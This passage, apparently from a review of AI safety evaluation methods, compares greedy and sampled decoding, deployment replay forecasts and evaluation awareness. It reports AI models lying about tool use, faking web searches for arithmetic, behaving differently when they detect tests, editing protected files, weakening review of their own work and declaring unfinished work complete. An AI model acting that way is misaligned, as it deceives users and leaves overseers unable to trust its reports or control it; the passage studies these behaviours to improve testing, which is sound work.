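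The lab's remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran slower. In a speed test, a smaller model took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds normally and 55 with an earlier version of the fix. The slowdown has since shrunk in at least one set-up. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) reports a slowdown of about 4% with a 4-billion-parameter model on a single graphics chip.

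Testers can use this remedy on a model they run themselves. When they test a model through a company's interface, they usually depend on whatever the company has installed, and NAAIMES warns that answers can vary there even at temperature zero.

### Whether the differences change safety verdicts

Two runs can produce different text but the same verdict, because a refusal can be worded in many ways. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, reran greedy safety tests on open models with about 8 billion parameters, using requests disguised with unusual characters. Only 12–58% of the answers came back identical, but 1.0–4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. The flips nearly cancelled out, and the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests moved by at most one percentage point according to the paper's supplement, though its main text gives a range of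 one to six. *The Instability of Safety* reports flips on 5–12% of prompts at temperature 0, some of which were errors by the judge.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that changing the batch flipped 0.51% of safety verdicts for three small models, but most of these apparent flips were scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 suspicious cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were refusals that the automatic scorer misclassified because their wording had changed. In a larger, automatically scored test of 15 models, flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39%, and flips toward refusal outnumbered flips toward compliance by 159 to 81. But in a third test, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips were toward compliance. When Kadadekar reran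 55 of the cases that had seemed to flip, 22 flipped again on standard software and none did with batch-invariant calculations.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), also by Kadadekar, tests a different numerical change. Switching between two 16-bit number formats altered 36–53% of the output, but every safety rate stayed within the study's margin of three percentage points.

For a benchmark of a few hundred prompts, this variation is mostly a nuisance, because a flip rate of 0.16% means less than one flip per 400 prompts. It could matter for a very strict standard. On AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, the same rate would mean about 19 flips, while the top grade allows only 12 violating answers.

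### Three meanings of "reproducible"

People who call a test reproducible may mean that a second run gives identical text, that the model's answers have the same probabilities as before, or that a second tester would reach the same conclusion. A test can be reproducible in one of these senses but not in another. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction, although their third category concerns whether individual answers keep their meaning.

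To support a safety claim, repeated tests need to reach the same conclusion about how likely the product is to give harmful answers. Suppose a company claims that at most 10% of its product's answers to a set of 400 prompts are harmful. Two laboratories each sample 20 answers per prompt with the product's settings, and find harm rates of 5.1% and 4.9%. Hardly any of their texts will match, yet both results support the claim. Two greedy runs could produce identical texts without supporting it, because they would return the same refusals whether the product's harm rate was 1% or 29%.

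Testers can reproduce identical text without greedy decoding. If they use batch-invariant calculations and record the random seed, they can sample answers at temperature 1 and later reproduce all of them on the same hardware and software. When a company's interface makes that impossible, they can save the answers so that others can at least repeat the judging. NAAIMES already advises testers to keep full logs.

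### Where a greedy run is the right tool

A greedy run is well suited to regression testing, which checks whether an update has accidentally changed a system's behaviour. Rane tested a memory-saving feature that stores a model's intermediate results as 8-bit numbers. Average accuracy over 3,380 capability questions moved by 0.13 points, so a tester who looked only at the average would have seen no problem. But about 3.4% of the results had flipped, twice as many as when Rane sent the same questions in a different order. Compared with one reference run, 63 answers had become right and 61 had become wrong.

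With batch-invariant calculations, reordering the questions changed nothing, so one run before an update and one after would be enough to attribute every flip to the update. On standard software, the tester must first measure how much results ordinarily vary between runs. Rane's check wrongly failed an unchanged system when it estimated that variation from a single pair of runs, and Rane recommends at least three.

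A greedy regression test can still miss gradual damage. If an update lowered the probability of a refusal from 0.999 to 0.70, the greedy answer might not change at all. A tester with access to the model's probabilities could catch the drop with little extra work by recording the probabilities of the first few tokens.

Deterministic runs are also useful for quick comparisons during development. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that even a small test can show that a method works if its effect is large enough. A developer choosing among a dozen versions of a model can reasonably drop one that gives harmful greedy answers to 40% of prompts when another does so for 5%. But repeatedly selecting versions by greedy score again risks tuning the model to its top answer, so the version chosen for release needs to be tested with the product's sampling settings.

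## The case that realistic prompts matter more than realistic decoding

The decoder affects how a model answers a given prompt, but how often a product gives harmful answers also depends on what people ask it. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks for something harmful, and the model complies with 5% of those requests and answers everything else safely. The product then gives 5 harmful answers per 100,000 messages. If switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised compliance to 8%, the product would give 8. If compliance stayed at 5% but one message in 100 asked for something harmful, it would give 50. Some researchers therefore put most of their effort into testing models on realistic prompts.

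In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI announced Deployment Simulation, a method that replays real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which gives the technical details, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues name three faults in ordinary safety tests, none of which involves the decoder: the prompts cover too few situations, testers pick them because they are difficult, and models can recognise them as tests.

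### Replaying real conversations

The method starts with recent conversations between users and a deployed model. OpenAI removes account identifiers and other identifying details, then draws user messages uniformly at random. For each one, it deletes the deployed model's reply and everything after it, and the candidate model writes a new reply. The candidate sees the drawn message and the whole conversation before it, including the deployed model's earlier replies.

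An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued. A judge model then labels each reply using a fixed list of categories, and the share of replies in each category is its forecast rate. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same judge with the same instructions on real traffic and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

Because the draw is uniform, requests appear in about the same proportions as in the product. But an older model shaped each conversation, and users might write differently to the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

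The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe fairly ordinary consumer chat.

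### How the forecasts turned out

The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories, from hate speech to lying about the use of tools. According to the paper, the team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release. OpenAI's announcement describes the forecasts as registered in advance, which for the revised set means before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. That matters more than filing before the release. The researchers also fixed two errors after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made their method look worse.

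They compared replay with two simpler ways of forecasting. The first uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and converts a model's score on them into an expected rate using data from past releases. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies for nine of the 20 categories. Challenging Prompts cover only disallowed content, so the last three rows have no forecast from them.

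| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Replay forecast | Forecast from difficult prompts | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
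| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

Across all the releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would typically be forecast as about 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay's forecast was within 5% of the result. For fabricated facts, repeating the previous model's rate would have been much closer than replay's forecast.

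Developers deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Where a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The two methods disagreed on only five cases. Three of those were in the extremism category, where neither model in each pair had given any unsafe answers to the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues reasonably counted these ties as misses, since a developer can't tell which model is worse from a test that returns zero for both. When they included smaller changes, replay got 20 of 27 directions right and the difficult prompts got 16.

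However, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as the previous model, GPT-5.2. It gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer can't identify those categories before the release. Compared with the difficult prompts, replay was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories, and its overall advantage was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

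Even so, the choice of prompts strongly affects the measured rate in these data. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts but produced harassment in 0.063% of its replies to real users, a ratio of about 330. Across the seven categories where the difficult prompts drew any unsafe answers, the ratio ranged from about 60 for sexual content to about 1,200 for violence. OpenAI selected those prompts for being hard, so the 21% is not a forecast for ordinary traffic. Difficult prompts can also underestimate the rate. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the ones on non-violent wrongdoing, but real users got about 11 per 100,000 replies.

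Rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. In a typical category, these weekly changes were larger than the change from one model to the next, but in the categories that moved most, the change of model mattered more. Some of the weekly movement probably reflects changes in what users were asking, but OpenAI was also updating the system prompt during those weeks, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

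### A failure nobody had written a test for

Calculator hacking, the last row in the table, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. Most people would not have thought to write a benchmark for this. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and concluded that the audit would have caught the behaviour before release. The new model produced it in response to ordinary requests, so the older conversations didn't need to contain any examples of it.

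This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and it was fairly common, so it is weak evidence about whether the audit would catch something rarer. The method also did much worse at predicting how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

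OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a failure at that rate would turn up once on average, and not at all 37% of the time. Yet a product that handled 100 million messages a day would produce 500 such failures in that day. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Measuring harms that rare requires other methods, such as oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias.

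OpenAI therefore uses replay alongside other tests. *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, divides the company's current practice into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. It places Deployment Simulation under monitoring, and discusses evaluation awareness, where a model recognises or says that it is being tested, under fixed tests.

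### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If it does, its score is weak evidence of how the product behaves, whichever decoding method the tester uses. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was real traffic or a test. They also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how people oversee or score it.

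| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The replayed conversations were close to real ones on all three measures. The traditional tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named "solution.py". When the fresh copy misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

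Being able to recognise a test is different from acting on it. The fresh copy classified 99.9% of answers to AIME, a mathematics competition, as tests, but the model never mentioned an alignment test while solving the problems. The traditional tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding, mathematics and other questions, but included no set of harmful chat requests like HarmBench. The short, repetitive requests in such sets may well be easy to recognise too, but these figures aren't evidence of that.

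There is better evidence that beliefs about a test affect a model's choices. Anthropic checked automated safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for internal signs that the model regarded the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts showed both signs, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know which way to adjust the audit results.

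### Agents that did worse in tests than in real use

OpenAI found that a benchmark made its own agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, look more dangerous than they were. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied tests in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle partway through a task and has to decide how to respond. All six models they studied succeeded less often in these tests than at similar decisions in real use. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well when it suspects a test and worse once it is in a product.

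This gap may arise because models misinterpret the purpose of the test. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. A coding agent might, for example, reach a file marked "do not edit". If it assumes the test measures whether it can finish the programming task, it may treat the marking as part of the puzzle and edit the file. It has less reason to assume this when working for a real customer.

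Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This experiment shows that beliefs about the objective can change a test score. The link between those beliefs and the gap between tests and real use is still a correlation, and it depends on how well the researchers matched test decisions with real ones. Telling every model the true objective wouldn't fix the benchmark, because real users don't tell an agent that they are checking whether it respects restrictions.

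*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports a similar pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with harmful requests more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as tests of its boundaries. The difference was 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had tried to steer the model. A common remedy is to suppress all of a model's awareness of being tested, and *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey from the same conference, assesses this among other existing mitigations. But if the two beliefs push compliance in opposite directions, suppressing both could raise or lower a score, depending on which was more common.

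In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating, then added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The Fable 5.2 result seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen, but the added line mentions what the benchmark measures as well as announcing a test. The drop could therefore be another effect of naming the objective, in which case the two results agree.

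Either way, a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use, and changing the decoder doesn't remove the error. If an agent has misunderstood what a test is for, sampling twenty runs with the product's settings will give a more precise estimate of a rate that differs from the one in use.

### Small rates over long tasks

Short benchmark prompts also don't test the long series of actions that agents take. A chat reply is one chance to do harm, while an agent may take hundreds of actions in a single task. If the actions are independent, the formula for the at-least-once rate applies, with actions in place of repeated answers. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a task of 500 actions has a 39% chance of including at least one harmful action. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per action would have to be under about one in 50,000.

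Real steps are not independent, so the risk over a whole task can be higher or lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give. OpenAI found in 2026 that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long tasks. If the rate of harmful actions were 0.05% per step in the first half of a 500-step task and 0.3% in the second half, the chance of at least one would be 58%, but extrapolating from a test of the first 50 steps would give about 22%. Harmful actions may also be concentrated in a few kinds of task. If the average were still 0.1% per step but all the risk fell on one task in ten, almost every risky task would include a harmful action, but the overall chance would be only about 10%.

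Counting failures per task in records of real use avoids this guesswork. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for Transluce, which researches AI behaviour. In the public collection SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete. If each session had 500 independent steps, the 1.9% rate would mean about one severe case in 26,000 steps, which a test of a few hundred short prompts would almost certainly miss.

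In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the same judges found rates of 0.0% and 0.1%. The difference fits the view that what people ask for and how they work matter a great deal. But the two groups may also have used different models, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

Replaying an agent's task is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's tools read and change files, websites and databases that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' results, using about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. To test it, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation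 and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them; guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against a GPT-5.4 judge, so a different judge might still tell them apart.

OpenAI also builds adversarial tests from failures it has seen in real use, and it reports that improving a model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Such tests don't show how common a failure is, but they do cover failures that occur in practice.

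### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Predictions based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data. When comparing two models, they correctly identified which would behave better in 64% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

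Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined these forecasts more closely for five OpenAI models. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. That error is large for any one category, though the rates spanned four orders of magnitude. Replaying WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in the product, even though the conversations were recorded well before that model existed.

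The public data failed where use has changed most. For six categories related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Real conversations can be a poor guide to a product that people now use for other things. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* makes the related point that a model may believe it is in real use during a test and still act differently in the product, if the test represents some other setting.

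One of Sheahan and Carroll's results weakens the case for realistic prompts. They replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations that try to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both sets, the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and admits uncertainty. Song and colleagues found a similarly close match between greedy and sampled rankings on capability tests, so prompts and decoding may not need to be very realistic if the goal is only to rank models.

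### Prompts and decoding change together

A replay differs from a typical greedy benchmark in several ways at once. It uses real requests instead of invented ones, includes the earlier conversation, and runs the candidate model in an environment meant to resemble the product, which presumably samples. When a replay predicts the product's behavior better than a benchmark does, any of these differences could explain the improvement. Williams and colleagues don't state their temperature or top-p, and they didn't compare decoding settings.

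One comparison comes close to addressing the question. GPT-5.4's own conversations were replayed with GPT-5.4, and the result was compared with its real traffic. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any large difference had to come from how the replay generated its answers. GPT-5.2's conversations were also replayed with GPT-5.4 using the same set-up, so the difference between the two replays shows the effect of the prompts alone.

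Most of the largest errors came from how the answers were generated, even though the prompts were realistic. If the generation method had matched the product's perfectly, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used for real traffic, and they have since corrected it. These errors count against the view that realistic prompts are enough.

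Temperature or top-p may not have caused the errors, because the pipeline includes tools as well as the decoder, and the largest error involved calculator hacking, which depends on a tool. The prompts in this comparison also differed very little, since both sets came from ChatGPT users only months apart. Replacing real conversations with benchmark prompts would be a much bigger change, as the gap between 21% and 0.063% for harassment suggests.

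To find out which matters more, a tester would need to run all four combinations of prompts and decoders on the same model, with the same judge. The figures below are invented to show how the results might look.

| | Benchmark prompts | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3% harmful | 0.02% harmful |
| The product's sampling settings | 6% harmful | 0.03% harmful |

Comparing only the greedy benchmark with the sampled conversations would show a hundredfold difference but not its cause. All four results together show that the prompts change the rate by a factor of 150 to 200 and the decoder by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A real experiment might come out quite differently, particularly for a model that often switches between refusing and complying with the same prompt. Researchers could run the experiment today on an open model with WildChat, but they could not get greedy results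 for the newest Claude and Gemini models.

Like the greedy benchmarks, replay takes only one answer per prompt. It can estimate the average harm rate, but it can't show whether the harm comes from a few requests that always get harmful answers or from many that occasionally do. It therefore can't estimate how often users who keep pressing "regenerate" will get at least one harmful answer.

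## Does sampling change the average rate of harmful answers?

Suppose a model's harm rate is 0 on 900 of 1,000 prompts, 0.1 on 80 and 0.9 on the other 20, and its greedy answer is harmful exactly when the prompt's harm rate exceeds one half. A greedy run then produces harmful answers to 20 prompts, or 2.0%. If testers instead sample one answer per prompt, they can expect 8 harmful answers from the group of 80 and 18 from the group of 20, for an average harm rate of 2.6%. If they sample ten answers per prompt, they can expect at least one harmful answer on about 72 prompts, or 7.2%.

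The greedy score can also overstate the sampled average. If 20 prompts have a harm rate of 0.6 and the other 980 have a rate of 0, the greedy score is still 2.0%, but the sampled average is 1.2%.

The one-half rule is a simplification. In an earlier example, a prompt had a refusal as its greedy answer and a harm rate of 76%, because compliant answers could begin in many ways. But the gap between the two averages follows a simple formula that doesn't depend on the rule:

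sampled average − greedy score = (A − B) / N

N is the number of prompts. A is the sum of the harm rates of all prompts whose greedy answer is safe. B is the sum, over all prompts whose greedy answer is harmful, of the chance that a sampled answer is safe. In the first example, A is 8 and B is 2, so sampling raises the average by 0.6 percentage points. In the second, A is 0 and B is 8, so sampling lowers it by 0.8 points.

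Sampling can reduce harmful answers only on prompts where the greedy answer is harmful. If 0.5% of a model's greedy answers are harmful, sampling can therefore lower the average rate by at most half a percentage point, but it could raise it by much more. If 40% are harmful, sampling could change the average substantially in either direction.

Temperature can change the harm rate of every prompt without changing the average. The harm rate of the two-branch prompt was about 16% at a temperature of 0.5, 29% at 1 and 38% at 2. Swapping the two opening probabilities, so that the model usually complies, changes these rates to about 80%, 67% and 58%. A set with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt averages 48% at all three temperatures, and greedy decoding would give 50%. Real prompt sets are less symmetrical, so only experiments can show how large the gap between the greedy and sampled averages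 usually is.

### Averages that stay level or fall

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, gave 100 harmful prompts to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They sampled 49 answers to each prompt under each of 49 decoding settings. The average harm rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The rates for individual prompts changed much more. As the temperature rose, the rate fell for many prompts and rose slightly from practically zero for others.

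Huang and colleagues reported that changing only the decoding settings could raise the share of harmful requests that open models answer from near zero to over 95%. In the experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, Huang's team generated 392 answers to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the one that looked most harmful, and judged only that one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, 392 attempts will produce at least one 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high success rate came from picking the most harmful-looking of many varied answers. No setting in the range Huang's team used made a single answer much more likely to be harmful.

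*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) shows the same split in a small experiment with plain harmful requests. The first three columns of figures give the harm rate for one answer per prompt, and the last gives how often at least one of 1,000 answers is harmful.

| Model | Greedy | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | At least one of 1,000, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
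| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 7% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 12% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence (circuit breakers) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 13% |

A single sampled answer was never more likely to be harmful than the greedy one, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was a quarter less likely. The greedy score would therefore slightly overestimate the harm from that model when each user gets one sampled answer. The paper's claim that higher temperatures lead to more harmful results is true of the at-least-once rate, which was 45%, 61% and 9% for the three models at a temperature of 0.7.

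In a much larger experiment, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) also found that individual verdicts changed far more than averages did. The experiment tested nine models from six families at six temperatures between 0 and 1, at full precision and in two compressed formats, and six judge models scored about 322,000 answers. For the more vulnerable models, up to 53% of decisions flipped at a temperature of 1, even where the average harm rate changed only modestly.

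The two findings are compatible. If 53 prompts in 100 had a harm rate of 40% and the rest had a rate of zero, the average would be 21%. A model that always answered the same 21 prompts harmfully would have the same average, but its answers would never flip. The experiment could also detect a large change in the average. Compressing the weights of SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model, to four bits raised its harm rate from 18.5% to 36.0%.

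### What flips in Larsen's experiment

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got answers with different labels.

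The table separates the temperatures. It shows the share of prompts that received more than one label among the five answers at that temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Some prompts flip even at temperature 0, probably because of the rounding differences described earlier. For Llama 3.1 8B, flips were more than four times as common at temperature 1 as at 0, yet the model fully complied least often at temperature 1. Its full compliance rate there was 3.0%, compared with 5.9% across all four temperatures, which implies an average of about 7% at the other three. Larsen warns that the lower rate may not mean safer behaviour, since sampling at higher temperatures can produce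 muddled answers that fail to carry out the request. Some answers may also have moved from full to partial compliance, which this rate doesn't count.

Larsen also checked how often one answer has the same label as the majority of the five answers at its temperature. Agreement was 97.7% at temperature 0, 95.0% at 0.7 and 94.2% at 1. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of single answers, because each answer is one of the five it is compared with. The temperature 0 figure shows that one greedy run predicts other greedy runs well, but not whether it predicts sampled answers. At temperature 1, testing with one sampled answer per prompt would give a different label from the majority on about 51 of the 876 prompts. The effect on the average could still be small, because some of those errors make the model look safer and others more dangerous.

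### Averages that rise

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a higher average rate of harmful answers with sampling in one of two model families. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary questions and answers with no safety-related content. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, then tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe instructions at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. At 0.7 they also used min-p sampling, set to discard any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one.

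The Llama-based models always had a higher average harm rate at temperature 0.7, while temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral-based ones. But the ranges of results for the five copies overlapped a great deal. Fraser and colleagues point out that someone who had trained only one copy might have reached a different conclusion about temperature. In the most extreme case, the measured harm rate of the same Llama set-up ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the random seed.

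With rates that high, the one-half rule would more naturally predict that sampling lowers the average. One possible reason it rose instead is the uniform wording of refusals, described earlier, but the paper doesn't test this.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) make the stronger claim that the average harmfulness score was consistently higher under sampling than under greedy decoding. They used the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench and drew 1,024 answers per prompt from three older open models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They scored each answer with HarmBench's classifier for how likely it was to be harmful, and conclude that none of the three models is robust when sampled.

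However, the plots that compare these two averages show only one prompt per model. If the greedy answer to a prompt is safe, the sampled average for that prompt can't be any lower, so a few such prompts can't show what happens over a whole benchmark. For all 100 prompts, Scholten and colleagues show an upper confidence limit on each prompt's harm rate, which is roughly the highest rate consistent with the answers they sampled. This limit is always above the observed rate, though with 1,024 answers the difference should be no more than a few percentage points. The results are good evidence that models with reassuring greedy scores can still be fairly likely to give harmful answers to some prompts, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap in the average, because the paper doesn't report the two averages for the full set.

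For two of the unlearning methods they tested, the mean score of the sampled answers matched the greedy score, although individual answers varied widely.

### How unevenly prompts carry the risk

An earlier comparison was between two models with the same average harm rate. One always failed on the same few prompts, and the other had a small, equal chance of failing on every prompt. Results in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* suggest that real models fall between the two, nearer the first. Its experiments sampled ten answers to each of the prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding.

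The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept about 95% of these refusals at a temperature of 1. If every prompt had the same 5% chance of losing its refusal, about 40% of the prompts would get at least one non-refusal in ten answers, but only 14% did. Most of the greedy refusals were therefore very stable, and the losses came mainly from about one prompt in seven, on which the model stopped refusing roughly a third of the time. Some of the prompts were harmless requests that the model had refused unnecessarily, so a lost refusal is not always a harmful answer.

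At a temperature of 2, the same model still refused only 84–89% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding, depending on the prompt set. For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7–1.4% of the answers sampled at this temperature were harmful across the seven models.

These figures cover the prompts with safe greedy answers, which make up A in the formula. The change in the average also depends on B, which reflects how often sampling gives a safe answer to a prompt whose greedy answer was harmful. Suppose 900 prompts in 1,000 have safe greedy answers and 5% of the sampled answers to them are harmful. Sampling then adds 45 harmful answers, and it would have to give safe answers to 45 of the other 100 prompts to cancel them out. This might happen with a weak model on borderline requests, but it seems unlikely if the model nearly always complies with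 those 100 prompts.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, provides a second estimate. To weaken refusals, Kaya started each answer with eight tokens of a compliant reply and let small models continue, which leaves many answers close to the line between refusing and complying. Two sampled runs of Llama-3.2-3B received different verdicts on 18.9% of the 562 prompts. The model's greedy harm rate in this test was 30.6%. If the average harm rate under sampling was similar and every prompt had the same chance of a harmful answer, the two runs should have disagreed on about 42% of prompts. If each prompt always or never produced a harmful answer, they wouldn't have disagreed at all. The observed 18.9% is a little under halfway between 0% and 42%.

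Kaya also shows that flips can nearly cancel out. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 barely affects its predictions of ordinary text, but it changed the verdict on 3–10% of greedy answers in the three models tested. Even so, the average harm rate moved by at most 1.2 percentage points in any of them. Greedy decoding and sampling differ more than the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model do, so the flips between them may not cancel as closely.

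### Why the studies disagree

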